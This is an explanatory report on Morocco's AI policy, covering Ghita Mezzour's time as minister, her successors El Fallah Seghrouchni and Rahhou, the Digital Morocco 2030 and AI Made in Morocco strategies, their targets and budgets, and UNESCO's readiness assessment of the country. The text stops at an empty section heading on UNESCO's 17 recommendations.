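# Ghita Mezzour and Morocco's AI policy

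## Ghita Mezzour and the ministry that makes AI policy

Ghita Mezzour is a Moroccan computer scientist who served as Minister Delegate for Digital Transition and Administrative Reform from October 2021 to October 2024. A minister delegate is a member of the Moroccan government who runs a portfolio under the head of government or a full minister. Mezzour's portfolio covered online public services, the digital economy and the modernisation of the state's administration. It also included artificial intelligence (AI), although her title did not mention it.

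Morocco had neither an AI law nor a national AI strategy when she took office. During her three years the country began to apply the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2021. A month before she left she launched Digital Morocco 2030, the national digital strategy. Her successor, the AI researcher Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, held the post when the national AI roadmap, AI Made in Morocco, followed in January 2026. In October 2026 the office became a full ministry with artificial intelligence first in its name, under Ahmed Rahhou, an engineer and former bank chief. (Ryad Mezzour, industry minister in the same government as Ghita Mezzour, is a different person.)

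### From research to government

Mezzour earned her bachelor's and master's degrees in communication systems at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), finishing the master's in 2008. She completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States in 2015. Latrech (2021), in *Ghita Mezzour Appointed Minister Delegate of Digital Transition In Morocco*, gives the doctorate's subject as "Computation, Organizations and Society", while Kasraoui (2022), in *Ghita Mezzour*, gives it as electrical and computer engineering. Al-Ramshi's profile, *غيثة مزور.. خبيرة الذكاء الاصطناعي التي عينها جلالة الملك وزيرة*, lists both fields, which would explain the difference.

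Back in Morocco, she taught at the International University of Rabat, where she rose from assistant to associate professor and became deputy director of a technology laboratory. Her research covered big data, cybersecurity and AI, and she led projects on youth employment and cyber threats with money from the US development agency and NATO. In another project, she used data science to compare the skills Moroccan employers wanted with those the universities taught, and she later returned to jobs and skills in her speeches as a minister.

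In 2018 she also founded Data in Seconds, a company that used AI to draw information from social networks, the press and websites, and sold the information to international organisations, government agencies and private firms. Kasraoui writes that she ran the company until she joined the government. King Mohammed VI appointed her on 7 October 2021.

### What a minister delegate can decide

Mezzour was minister delegate to the head of government, who at the time was Aziz Akhannouch. Under Morocco's 2011 constitution, someone in that position has a lot of work but fairly little final authority. The king picks the head of government from the party that comes first in the election to the lower house, and appoints the other ministers on the head of government's proposal. He can also dismiss a minister after consulting the head of government. The king chairs the Council of Ministers, which debates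 the strategic direction of the state and certain classes of bill. Most ordinary policy goes through the Government Council, where the head of government presides and ministers discuss public policies, bills and decrees. The head of government can issue regulations and delegate some powers to ministers.

A minister delegate is a member of the government in her own right. She can draft bills, run programmes, convene other ministries and negotiate with a body such as UNESCO. She cannot enact a law, and she can commit the whole government to a national strategy only if the head of government backs it. She also does not run the programmes alone, because the Digital Development Agency, a public body that parliament created through a 2017 law, is responsible for carrying out the state's digital strategy.

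Parliament passes laws and questions ministers, and its members can propose their own bills. Both houses took up AI while Mezzour was in office. The lower house set up a temporary working group on AI, and the higher education minister appeared before it on 19 March 2024, according to *بالأرقام.. وزير التعليم العالي يستعرض بمجلس النواب منجزات وتحديات الوزارة* (2024), published by the Authenticity and Modernity Party (PAM), a partner in the governing coalition. He described two new schools for AI engineers and a rise in accredited digital degree courses from 238 to 382 within a year. These were his ministry's responsibility, so Mezzour did not control the training of skilled people, a large part of what a country needs for AI.

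The next month, an opposition group in the upper house, that of the Moroccan Labour Union, went further and tabled a bill to regulate AI and create a national agency to implement, monitor and update an AI strategy. The bill did not come from Mezzour's ministry, though the headline of Morocco World News' *Morocco Proposes Establishment of National Agency for AI Governance* (2024) could be read as announcing a government plan.

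### The national committee of 2022

Mezzour made an early promise on AI in March 2022, when UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, visited Rabat. During the visit, the education minister, Chakib Benmoussa, announced that Morocco would officially implement the Recommendation, and Mezzour promised a body to carry it out, according to The North Africa Post's *Ethics and AI*.

English and Arabic reports describe the body differently. Latrech (2022), in *Morocco, UNESCO Pledge to Strengthen Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, quotes Mezzour as promising a national commission to "monitor the AI situation in the country", which sounds like a watchdog. The Arabic account by Al-Ramshi (2022), in *وزارة الانتقال الرقمي تترأس لجنة قيادة وطنية لتفعيل توصية “اليونسكو”*, is more precise and more modest. It says a national committee under her ministry would assess the state of AI in Morocco and use the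 result to draw up a roadmap for applying the Recommendation. Mezzour justified the step as in keeping with the momentum AI already had in the kingdom.

UNESCO's *Rapport d’évaluation de l’état de préparation à l’intelligence artificielle*, its 2024 assessment of how ready Morocco was to apply the Recommendation, records that Mezzour chaired the committee's first meeting on 10 November 2022, nearly eight months after the promise. (The same report dates the Rabat announcement to 23 March 2022, but the 24th is the better date because Al-Ramshi gives Thursday the 24th and The North Africa Post also says it was a Thursday.) A second meeting followed on 25 September 2023, with 19 people from 10 organisations. Al-Sabbar writes in *الوزيرة غيثة مزور تترأس الاجتماع الثاني للجنة القيادة الوطنية* that Mezzour chaired this meeting too and that the members reviewed their progress. Mezzour described the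 committee's aim as putting AI systems at the service of individuals and societies.

The diagnosis also came while Mezzour was minister, though UNESCO did much of it. UNESCO staff and her ministry consulted more than 300 people, and 23 ministries and government agencies took part. Gabriela Ramos, a UNESCO assistant director-general, presented the findings in Rabat on 17 May 2024, according to PAM's *مساعِدة المديرة العام لليونسكو* (2024).

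The government did not adopt a roadmap specific to AI before Mezzour left. UNESCO's assessment ends with recommendations for one, but also notes that Morocco still had no official AI strategy. Two meetings in ten months are few for a body meant to monitor a technology, if that was ever the intention. UNESCO recommended that a different body, the commission Morocco had just created to follow the national digital strategy, take charge of AI as well. It seems fair to count the committee and the diagnosis as done, and the roadmap as something that Mezzour prepared and others finished.

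### The "dedicated system" of 2023

On 6 October 2023, Mezzour went back to Lausanne to lecture on Morocco's "digital potential" at EPFL, which had given her an alumni award that year. EPFL's *Ghita Mezzour* (2023) summarises her argument that Morocco would build infrastructure and train its young people in the latest technologies to draw investment and become a country that produces and exports digital products. The summary does not mention AI, but she gave much the same reasons when she spoke about AI two and a half weeks later.

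That second occasion was a national symposium on the responsible use and development of AI, which her ministry held with UNESCO in Salé, across the river from Rabat. UNESCO counted 170 participants. Her AI policy is perhaps best known for a phrase in English-language reports of the symposium, which say that Morocco wanted to create a "dedicated system" for AI. The Moroccan Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Morocco Pioneers Ethical AI Implementation with Dedicated System Ambitions* places the speech on a Monday without giving the date. The national human rights council, whose secretary-general also spoke, dates the opening session to Monday 23 October 2023 (CNDH, 2023).

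Mezzour made an economic case for a dedicated system, saying it would drive innovation and growth and bring new services, jobs and better skills. She pointed to AI research centres in Oujda, Rabat, Fez and Benguerir as a sign that the work had started, and said her ministry wanted start-ups and the outsourcing industry in particular to benefit.

The phrase "dedicated system" could mean a law, an institution or something looser. Neither the foreign ministry's account nor the other English report, vLex's *Morocco Plans to Establish Dedicated Artificial Intelligence System*, names a bill or an agency. The best clue is a later speech, on 16 April 2024, in which Mezzour told a meeting of the American Chamber of Commerce in Casablanca that Morocco should look for good practices to strengthen a responsible and inclusive AI *manzuma*. Al-Ramshi (2024), in *غيثة مزور تسلط الضوء على أهمية تحديد الفرص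 والتحديات*, gives the word in Arabic, where it can mean either "system" or "ecosystem". "Ecosystem" fits the speech in Salé far better, because that speech dealt with research centres, start-ups, jobs and skills, which people usually list when they talk about an ecosystem. A translator who chose "system" instead would have produced the odd phrase in the English reports.

Another reason to doubt that she meant a law is that she spoke separately of the need for rules in the same speech. The foreign ministry reports that she called for a comprehensive ethical framework, and Al-Wali, in *سلا.. الوزيرة غيثة مزور تفتتح أشغال المناظرة الوطنية*, reports her argument that Morocco would get the most out of AI if people developed and used it responsibly within such a framework. She would hardly have needed to ask for this framework if the "dedicated system" had been a set of rules. This inference rests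 on reports and translations, and her original words could contradict it.

Whether Mezzour kept the promise depends on how it is read. If it meant a law, she did not keep it, since UNESCO found in 2024 that Morocco had no law dedicated to AI. Nor did she keep it if it meant a new state institution, because the only proposal for an AI agency in those months was the opposition's bill. A promise of an ecosystem is harder to judge, because an ecosystem has no opening date and a minister can always cite some part of it that is growing. Some parts existed before Mezzour spoke. One of them, AI Movement, the AI centre of Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, gained standing a few weeks later, when it became a centre under UNESCO's auspices in November 2023, but the university had built it.

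She took the same position at the Casablanca meeting in April 2024, where she spoke of the need to identify both the opportunities and the challenges of AI. She also invited foreign companies to invest in Moroccan technology, whose main asset, in her view, was the country's young specialists. That September she launched Digital Morocco 2030, her last major act in the post.

### A researcher takes over

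On 23 October 2024 the king received a reshuffled government at the palace in Rabat, and El Fallah Seghrouchni replaced Mezzour, with the same title. Mezzour had come from a university and a start-up, while her successor was a leading academic in the field. According to Faouzi (2024), in *Morocco’s AI Trailblazer*, El Fallah Seghrouchni holds a doctorate in computer science from Pierre and Marie Curie University in Paris and was a professor at the Sorbonne. She works on multi-agent systems, in which several programs act independently but have to coordinate. She chaired the field's main international conference in 2020, supervised 35 doctoral students and published more than 200 papers.

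El Fallah Seghrouchni also knew the institutions she would now deal with as a minister. She sat on UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology, and until her appointment she was executive president of the AI Movement centre. UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, a biography from her time in government, lists her as the centre's honorary president.

The office had the same limits under El Fallah Seghrouchni. In 2025 she told parliament that the government planned a directorate for AI, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Morocco Anchors ‘Digital 2030’ Strategy in AI*. A directorate is a department inside a ministry, so this plan was more concrete than a "dedicated system" and within a minister delegate's reach. Her superior, head of government Akhannouch, made the larger announcement. At the first National AI Conference, in Salé in July 2025, he declared that Morocco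 aimed to have a national strategy dedicated to AI, according to La Vie Éco's *Akhannouch*. The strategy was still only an aim more than three years after Mezzour spoke of a roadmap in Rabat. AI Made in Morocco came out six months after the conference.

### A ministry of artificial intelligence

Morocco voted on 23 September 2026. PAM, until then a coalition partner, came first, and Fatima Ezzahra El Mansouri, the coordinator of its collective leadership, became head of government. The king appointed her 32-member government on 16 October. Emarat Al Youm's *المغرب.. الإعلان عن حكومة جديدة برئاسة المنصوري تضم وزارة للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Transition and Administrative Reform, headed by Rahhou, among the government's new features.

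Rahhou holds largely the same portfolio as Mezzour did, but at a higher rank. He is a full minister, with a minister delegate, Aïcha Guellaa, working under him. He has no more power to enact laws than Mezzour had, since his bills still have to pass the Government Council and parliament. But he gains his own department and a stronger position among the other ministers, which may matter a good deal in a field where different ministries are responsible for schools, data and public services.

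Some Moroccans wondered whether the country needed such a ministry. *Morocco and Artificial Intelligence* (Chtatou, 2026) describes a paradox. American researchers did much to invent AI and American companies dominate a large part of the industry, yet the United States has no federal ministry for it, while Morocco, which did not invent AI, has put it in a ministry's name. Chtatou treats this with more humour than alarm, and judges the ministry by whether it can become a catalyst for science and business. The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because a country that has to catch up has more reason to organise the effort through government than a leading country, which can leave much to its companies and universities. The ministry would still have to do that organising, since adding AI to its name is not enough.

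Most of the early criticism was about the minister himself. Rahhou was 68 when he took office. Some critics said he was not an AI specialist, and others said he was too old for a technology they associated with the young. Le 360's *Ahmed Rahhou au ministère de l’IA*, a commentary from 20 October 2026, responds to both objections by pointing to his career. Rahhou graduated from the École polytechnique in Paris in 1980 and from the French national telecommunications school in 1982, and he began in the computing department of the airline Royal Air Maroc. From 2009 he ran CIH Bank, where he moved services online and launched a mobile app in 2014. He has also managed the food company Lesieur Cristal and represented Morocco at the European Union, and from March 2021 he led the Competition Council, the country's competition authority.

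The commentary concedes that none of this makes Rahhou an AI researcher, but argues that a minister's job is to understand what is at stake, gather people who know the technology and make decisions, not to design algorithms. This is a convincing reply to the critics of his age, who had cited his birth date without explaining why it mattered. It only partly answers the doubts about his expertise, because his two predecessors could judge technical advice for themselves, and he will depend more on the people he hires. Four days after the appointment it was too early to judge him, and Le 360 accepts that critics may fairly question a minister's qualifications, strategy and budget, and that experience guarantees nothing.

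Within weeks, the daily *Assabah* reported a quarrel between Rahhou and Guellaa over their powers. The report appeared in its issue of 23 November 2026, citing unnamed sources, and Le 360's *Rahhou vs Guellaa* summarised it the evening before. The sources say Rahhou wants to confine Guellaa, the minister delegate for administrative reform, to digitising the administration. They say her mandate is wider and includes modernising the civil service, simplifying procedures, improving services and introducing new management methods. Several officials also reportedly complain that Rahhou treats her like the ministry's secretary-general, a civil servant who takes the minister's instructions, although she is a member of the government appointed by royal decree.

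The account needs caution because it rests on one newspaper, whose sources all seem to take Guellaa's side, and Le 360's summary carries no reply from Rahhou or Guellaa. The disagreement is still plausible. Mezzour and El Fallah Seghrouchni were each responsible for both digital policy and administrative reform, so nobody had to divide the two portfolios. With two members of government in the same ministry, the roles have to be divided, and according to *Assabah*'s sources the division was still unclear five weeks after the appointments.

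## AI in the Digital Morocco 2030 strategy

Digital Morocco 2030 is mainly a plan for online government and for jobs and exports in the digital sector, and AI has a supporting role in it. Mezzour's ministry issued it on 25 September 2024. The strategy has two axes, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The first is online public services, where the government wants fewer and faster procedures. The second is the digital economy, which covers outsourcing, startups and the use of digital tools by small firms.

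Both axes depend on what the U.S. Commerce Department's *Morocco Country Commercial Guide* calls enablers: cloud computing, AI and connectivity, and talent. An online benefit application, for example, requires secure storage for the file, an internet connection for the applicant, and people to write and maintain the software. The government chose a hybrid cloud model, according to the news site 7news. A sovereign cloud under national rules would hold sensitive data, and businesses would use a public cloud.

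Akhannouch, then head of government, said by video at the launch that the state was committing 11 billion dirhams (about $1.1 billion) for 2024 to 2026, the state news agency MAP reported. Ministries also signed agreements that day to expand outsourcing, pay for 550 doctoral scholarships by 2026 and improve vocational training in digital skills.

### The 2030 targets

The table combines figures from MAP, 7news, the U.S. Commerce Department and Middle East Online's *Morocco unveils ‘Digital Morocco 2030’ strategy* (2024).

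| Measure | Starting point | 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| Digital exports | 17.9 billion dirhams (2023) | 40 billion dirhams |
| People trained in digital skills each year | 14,000 (2022) | 100,000 |
| Jobs in the digital sector | 140,000 (2023) | 240,000 new jobs, or 270,000 in total |
| Startups | 1,000 (expected for 2026) | 3,000 |
| UN ranking for online government | 113th, 100th or 90th | 50th |

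Digital exports have to grow by about 12% a year to reach the 2030 target of 2.23 times the 2023 figure. At that rate, they would reach roughly 22.5 billion dirhams in 2025 and 25 billion in 2026. 7news reports expected revenue of 25 billion in 2026 and 40 billion in 2030 from outsourcing alone, so "digital exports" seems to mean little more than outsourcing, the work that Moroccan call centres and IT firms do for foreign clients. The latest total is still the 17.9 billion for 2023. *وزير الذكاء الاصطناعي يعلن إطلاق نموذج لغوي مغربي مفتوح المصدر خلال سنة 2027* (Al-Makhtoum, 2026), a detailed account of the ministry's budget presentation in November 2026, gives no newer one.

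Sources differ on the jobs target. MAP and Middle East Online report a target of creating 240,000 jobs, while 7news gives a target of growing the sector from 140,000 jobs to 270,000. That increase of 130,000 is exactly the number of jobs that the government and the outsourcing industry agreed at the launch to create, so 7news may have mistaken the outsourcing figures for those of the whole sector. The difference matters for judging the result. If the sector started with 140,000 jobs, creating 240,000 more would bring it to 380,000, so a total of 240,000 digital jobs in 2030 would miss the target as MAP states it.

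To reach the target of 100,000 people a year, training has to rise sevenfold from its 2022 level. Akhannouch said the government wanted to triple the number of university graduates in digital subjects by 2027, but even tripling the whole 2022 figure would give only 42,000 people a year. The rest would have to come from vocational institutes and coding boot camps. The U.S. Commerce Department describes the target as 100,000 people by 2030, without a yearly figure, which would be far easier to reach. MAP's report of Akhannouch's speech gives 100,000 a year and is the better source.

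Sources differ on the starting rank. MAP reports a target of rising from 113th to 50th in the UN's e-government development index, while Middle East Online reports a target of rising from 100th to 50th in the UN online services index. Online services are only one of three components of the e-government index, alongside telecoms infrastructure and human capital. Morocco ranked 90th in the full index in 2024, according to the U.S. Commerce Department, so 113th was either an older rank or a rank in something else. The 2024 rank is the most useful baseline for the full index, and it leaves 40 places to gain.

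According to 7news, the strategy planned high-impact AI projects in public services, help for local businesses that wanted to adopt AI, and education to prepare firms and the public. We Are Tech Africa also lists support for AI use cases, the recruitment of foreign experts, ways of evaluating AI systems, and discussion of their social and legal effects. These plans have no numerical targets or deadlines, whereas the strategy aims to bring internet access to 1,800 rural areas by 2026. In May 2025, many of the AI initiatives were still at the project stage.

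### AI Made in Morocco

El Fallah Seghrouchni presented the AI Made in Morocco roadmap in Rabat in January 2026. According to Middle East AI News' *New 'AI Made in Morocco' strategy aims for $10 billion impact*, its targets for 2030 are a contribution of 100 billion dirhams to GDP, 50,000 AI-related jobs and 200,000 graduates trained in AI skills. The roadmap has three pillars: sovereignty and trust; innovation and competitiveness; and impact, adoption and influence. Officials also use the name "Morocco AI 2030", which appears to refer to the same programme because the pillars are the same.

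Later accounts have already stated some of the targets less precisely. In September, *Morocco is officially entering its AI era* (El Khyat, 2026) described the 50,000 jobs as "direct and indirect" and the 200,000 graduates as 200,000 people. A month later, The North Africa Post's *Government Bets on AI and Digital Tools to Overhaul the Social State* described them as 200,000 AI specialists. A short course could train 200,000 people to use AI tools, but training that many specialists in four years would be a very different undertaking.

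The Jazari Institutes are the roadmap's main instrument for research and training. The government launched the network in July 2025 and wants it to cover all 12 regions, with each institute working on subjects that suit the local universities and economy. The institutes are to train people, do applied research with companies, share data and computing platforms, and help bring new AI products to market. A hub in Rabat, Jazari Root, coordinates them. According to Middle East AI News, the first regional centre is in Guelmim-Oued Noun, in the south, and the second is in Nador, in the north-east. Spreading the centres out brings research to regions that have had little of it, but risks dividing a small number of specialists among a dozen sites.

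The roadmap also provides for a National Data Factory, which would organise the public sector's data, and a National Software Forge, where government bodies would share algorithms and AI components. Both would run on the sovereign cloud. Plans for the cloud include a 50-megawatt facility and a 500-megawatt data centre powered by renewable energy in Dakhla, a coastal city in Western Sahara, the disputed territory that Morocco mostly controls.

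Much of the technology comes from foreign companies. The ministry signed a memorandum with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, to set up a joint research laboratory. Oracle, the American software company, announced in May 2024 that it would open cloud regions, or clusters of data centres, in Casablanca and Settat, at an estimated cost of $140 million over five years. The North Africa Post's *Morocco Pivots Toward Cloud Computing and AI to Power Next Growth Phase* reports that the Casablanca region opened in 2026 and presents it as a gain for digital sovereignty because the data stay in the country.

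That is only partly convincing. Moroccan officials use "digital sovereignty" to mean national control over data, computing and technology. Oracle's data centres keep the data in Morocco, but an American company runs the computing. This may be enough for a bank or a retailer, but for tax files or health records it is a weaker guarantee than a cloud under Moroccan management. That is presumably why the 2024 strategy kept a separate sovereign cloud for sensitive data.

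### One hundred billion dirhams, once or twice

In September 2024 Middle East Online reported that the whole digital strategy would contribute 100 billion dirhams to GDP. In January 2026 El Fallah Seghrouchni gave the same amount and the same year, 2030, for AI alone, according to Middle East Online's *Morocco deploying huge investments in artificial intelligence*. Neither report mentions the other use of the figure or explains how anyone would measure it.

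The government may have moved its 100 billion target from the digital economy to AI, or it may have two targets that happen to be equal. AI could also be part of the digital total, which should then now be well above 100 billion. This last reading is the most natural because the roadmap sits under Digital Morocco 2030, but no report gives a higher total. Adding the two figures to get 200 billion would certainly be wrong.

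Dividing the AI target of 100 billion dirhams by the target of 50,000 AI jobs gives 2 million dirhams of output per job, about $200,000. The same calculation for the whole digital strategy, with its 240,000 jobs, gives about 417,000 dirhams. AI workers are unlikely to produce nearly five times as much as other digital workers, so the AI target makes sense only if it includes gains in banks, farms, factories and offices that use the technology.

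Such gains are difficult to measure. Statisticians can count the sales and costs of AI companies, but to credit AI with a better harvest or a faster bank they have to estimate what would have happened without it, and the result depends heavily on that estimate. The size of the target also depends on whether the 100 billion dirhams is a yearly amount by 2030 or a total for all the years up to then. A yearly amount would be very ambitious for four years. It would equal about 6% of Morocco's current GDP of roughly $170 billion, close to the 6.8% that the U.S. Commerce Department gives for the entire tech sector, including telecoms companies.

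La Nouvelle Tribune's *Adopt AI* (2026) reports that at the Adopt AI summit in Paris on 3 and 4 December 2026, Rahhou spoke of 10 billion dirhams of additional GDP from AI by 2030. This latest figure is a tenth of the earlier 100 billion dirhams, but the difference is more likely a mix-up of currencies than a real cut, since 100 billion dirhams is about $10 billion. The word "additional" suggests that the ministry means growth beyond what the economy would otherwise produce, not the size of an AI industry.

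### What existed by September 2026

On 8 September 2026, two weeks before the election, the ministry presented the roadmap's progress in Rabat and said the roadmap was moving into implementation, according to *الرباط.. تقديم أبرز مستجدات خارطة الطريق "المغرب للذكاء الاصطناعي 2030"* on Maroc.ma, the government's official portal. According to El Khyat, the main products are Idarati AI, an assistant that helps people understand and complete administrative procedures, and a sovereign AI marketplace, where users could get AI tools that run on infrastructure under Moroccan control. The ministry was launching the marketplace and still building the Jazari network.

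At the end of September, the ministry and Mistral released two open-source tools for Darija, the Arabic that Moroccans speak at home. Anyone can download and adapt them. *Morocco Releases First Open-Source Darija AI Tools From Mistral Partnership* (Whitehead, 2026) calls them the partnership's first concrete output, and *IA en darija* (Alami, 2026) names government departments, startups and researchers as the intended users. The release came about eight months after the memorandum, which is quick for a government project. The tools serve an obvious need, because commercial models handle Darija much less well than French or English.

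The Jazari Institutes progressed more slowly. In mid-November, more than a year after the network's launch, the government expected four of its components to become operational "in the near future", according to El Khyat's *Morocco has 2.5 billion DH plan for AI startups* (2026). Le 360's *2,5 milliards de dirhams pour les startups* reports that Rahhou made getting the institutes into operation one of his four priorities. This suggests that the centres El Fallah Seghrouchni's ministry had announced were not yet working at full strength.

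### Rahhou's programme for 2027

Rahhou kept the roadmap he inherited. He presented his ministry's draft budget to a committee of the lower house on 10 November 2026 and answered questions from the full house six days later. Naim (2026) reports in *Morocco Plans AI Push to Transform Public Services, Support Businesses* that Rahhou promised in that session to carry out AI Made in Morocco alongside Digital Morocco 2030 and to favour projects with measurable results. The king had just called for new national strategies on AI and other subjects, so another plan may follow.

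The best-known item in the programme is an open-source national language model, due in 2027. The ministry is collecting Moroccan material for it, and Al-Makhtoum reports about 300 million "text units" and 150 gigabytes of documents. If the units are tokens, the word fragments in which developers count training text, 300 million is enough to adapt an existing model but far too few to train a modern one from scratch, since developers of leading models use trillions. Drawing on the committee's report, Yaakoubi (2026) writes in *وزارة الذكاء الاصطناعي تراهن على توفير نماذج مغربية ومنصة سيادية* that the ministry has run its first trials of adapting a model to Darija and is setting up a Moroccan benchmark for evaluating models. The national model may therefore turn out to be a foreign one further trained on Moroccan material. It would still be useful and much cheaper to build, but would fit the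 slogan "made in Morocco" less well.

The ministry is also preparing 10,000 hours of Darija recordings, more than a year of continuous speech, with accurate transcripts. Yaakoubi lists the recordings among material the ministry has already gathered, while Al-Makhtoum and El Khyat (2026), in *Morocco is building an AI plan. And Darija is part of it*, describe them as in preparation. It is also unclear whether Voxtral, a speech recognition model that the ministry is developing with Mistral, has been released. Yaakoubi writes that it is already available as open source, while Al-Makhtoum and El Khyat write that the partners are still developing it and working towards an open release. Both accounts may be right, because Whitehead's report on the September tools lists Voxtral among its subjects, and the partners could have released a first version and continued to improve it.

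The work on administrative procedures is further along. Officials have mapped about 2,800 procedures and analysed some 10,000 legal texts to find requirements missing from the map. Idarati AI draws on this material. A chatbot that answers from a checked list of procedures is less likely to invent a form or a fee than one that relies on text from the internet, so the mapping may help ordinary users more than the language model does.

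The ministry next wants a voice version of the assistant, for phones and computers, and an AI agent that follows an application from the first request to the decision. This step is harder because the agent would need access to the computer systems of each department involved, and the U.S. Commerce Department lists poor coordination between institutions as an obstacle to Morocco's digital plans. The ministry also plans a general legal assistant, a guide for people starting a business and a meeting assistant that transcribes Darija and will later handle Amazigh, one of the country's two official languages.

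For work that needs more powerful AI tools, the ministry plans to hide sensitive data locally before sending a request and restore it in the answer. An official could then ask for help with a letter without sending the citizen's name to an outside company. The method protects privacy only as well as the software recognises sensitive data, and a rare illness or unusual job can identify a person even without a name.

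The programme also includes a dashboard that will record active users, completed tasks, user satisfaction, time saved and the cost of each operation. These measures are more modest than a share of GDP and much easier to check. If the ministry publishes the figures, outsiders can judge the assistants by their use.

### Money spent, budgeted and hoped for

According to Yaakoubi's account, by mid-October the ministry had committed 108.9 million dirhams, or 6.31%, of the 1.73 billion available in its 2026 budget, which covers all its work and not only AI. It had paid about 96 million dirhams, or 88.23% of the committed amount. The commitment rate for investment alone was 2.61%.

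| Amount in dirhams | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 96 million | Ministry's 2026 budget, payments by mid-October | Spent |
| 1.73 billion | Ministry's 2026 budget, total available | Budgeted |
| 11 billion | Digital Morocco 2030, 2024 to 2026 | Promised at the launch |
| 1.4 billion | Oracle's two cloud regions | Private investment, one region open |
| 2.5 billion | Startups | Sought |
| 100 billion | Contribution of AI to GDP by 2030 | Hoped for |

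Rahhou told parliament that the government was working to mobilise 2.5 billion dirhams for startups, according to Alyaoum24's *الحكومة تكشف عن خطة بـ2.5 مليار درهم لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي بالمغرب*. El Khyat points out that this does not mean startups can already apply for the money. The sum is larger than the ministry's entire 2026 budget, so most of it would have to come from investors, banks or other public funds. In late 2025, the previous government announced 1.3 billion dirhams for tech startups, and it is unclear whether the new figure includes that money.

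It is also hard to tell how much of the 11 billion the state has spent. The North Africa Post, citing the weekly *Finances News Hebdo*, reports that public funding for digital transformation exceeded 1.7 billion dirhams in 2024, up from 11 million in 2021. Spread evenly, the 11 billion would have come to nearly 3.7 billion a year. Either other ministries and agencies hold a large part of the money, or the programme started well behind schedule.

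The ministry's commitment rate was low in 2026 largely because one transfer of 1.52 billion dirhams, almost nine-tenths of the budget, was still waiting for approval from the state's budget directorate in mid-October. Without it, the ministry had about 210 million dirhams and had committed roughly half, which is slow for that time of year, though not drastically so. The delay left most of the 2026 budget unavailable for the first nine months of a year in which the government said it was putting its AI roadmap into practice.

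## Morocco's part in UNESCO and UN work on AI

While Mezzour's ministry was preparing Digital Morocco 2030, Moroccan officials were working on AI with UNESCO and at the UN General Assembly. UNESCO gave the ministry an assessment of the country and 17 recommendations. Omar Hilale, Morocco's ambassador to the UN, became a prominent supporter of the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States led.

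### A recommendation that states apply by choice

UNESCO's *Recommandation sur l'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle* (2022) asks the organisation's 193 member states to apply it voluntarily, through laws or other measures that suit their constitutions. Governments have no obligation to follow it, and any that announce its "implementation" largely decide what that involves.

The Recommendation covers 11 policy areas, including ethical impact assessments, data, the environment, gender equality, education, work and health. It has no fixed definition of AI because the technology will change. It applies to systems that process information in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour. Its principles include transparency, accountability and human control over decisions. For a government chatbot, transparency means that people must always know they are dealing with a machine.

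When Morocco pledged to apply the Recommendation in March 2022, Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general, called AI "a new axis" in its cooperation with the country. Benmoussa, the education minister, linked the pledge to the New Development Model, a long-term plan for Morocco's economy and society. Latrech wrote at the time that Morocco "has implemented" the Recommendation. This was premature, because the steering committee did not meet until November 2022 and UNESCO's support project began only in April 2023.

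AI Movement, a centre that Mohammed VI Polytechnic University created in 2020, gave Morocco a more lasting link with UNESCO. In 2023 it became UNESCO's first "category 2" centre for AI in Africa, which means it works under UNESCO's auspices but is not part of the organisation. Its tasks are applied research, training and building skills, mainly in Africa, so Morocco can offer other African countries expertise that carries UNESCO's name. The university had already held an AI forum with UNESCO in 2018.

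### How UNESCO assessed the country

The readiness assessment follows a standard method, UNESCO's *Méthode d’évaluation de l’état de préparation* (2023). Morocco, Chile, Brazil and Senegal were the four countries in a project that UNESCO ran with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which paid for the Moroccan work. Saida Belouali, a Moroccan expert, applied the method, ran the workshops and prepared the report with several colleagues.

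The team sent the method's questionnaire to public and private organisations, then discussed the answers in workshops. One workshop on 24 July 2023 drew 55 people from 32 organisations. Four more on 17 and 18 October drew 53 people from 27 organisations, and the symposium in Salé followed a few days later.

UNESCO counts more than 300 participants, including people from the 23 ministries and agencies. Attendance at the workshops, the symposium and the steering committee's second meeting adds up to 297, so UNESCO probably counted some people more than once. It also warns that the consultation was not a survey, because people chose whether to take part. The consultation was a reasonable way to learn what ministries, companies and universities wanted, but it cannot show what Moroccans in general think about AI.

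The participants disagreed most about regulation. Many from industry feared rigid rules, and employers' groups wanted companies to adopt AI faster. Others worried about excessive collection of personal data and about who controls the country's data, software and cloud services. But they agreed that Morocco needed a clear data policy and rules flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

The assessment covered five dimensions.

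| Dimension | Strengths | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Laws on electronic transactions, consumer protection, personal data and cybercrime | No AI law, and no specific rules on liability for AI or on public purchases of it |
| Society and culture | Women about 42% of engineering graduates in 2018 | No policy on AI's environmental effects or its use for cultural heritage |
| Science and education | 1,123 AI research publications in 2022 | Research spending of about 0.75% of GDP, few courses on AI ethics |
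| Economy | Growth in AI venture capital between 2020 and 2023 | Less AI investment than in Tunisia or Egypt |
| Infrastructure | Internet in 87.4% of households, Africa's most powerful supercomputer | A need for more data hosting and computing capacity |

The legal findings are the most useful because they identify specific problems. Morocco's 2009 data protection law gives people rights over the personal data that organisations collect about them. AI can also infer personal facts from data that looks harmless, such as an illness from a list of purchases, and UNESCO wanted the law to take account of such inferences.

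People harmed by an AI system can sue under Morocco's general civil law, but they may struggle to show what went wrong when several companies built and ran the system. UNESCO suggested that Morocco consider two European Commission ideas on liability: a presumption that the system caused the damage, and easier access to evidence.

UNESCO cites a 2020 finance ministry study that put 34.8% of Moroccan jobs at high risk of automation over about 15 years. The study was done before chatbots could do much office work, so it is a poor guide to which jobs today's AI might replace. The growth in research is hard to measure from UNESCO's figures, because UNESCO gives the starting figure of 89 publications for 2012 in one place and for 2012 to 2017 in another.

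UNESCO also cites the Government AI Readiness Index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, which ranked Morocco 88th of 193 countries in 2023 and sixth in Africa. When Ramos presented the assessment's findings in Rabat in May 2024, she praised Morocco's engineers and open data, and said its political will could make it "a leading center for AI investment", according to The North Africa Post's *UNESCO presents Morocco’s AI Readiness Assessment Report*. The assessment had found that investment was low.

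### What became of the 17 recommendations

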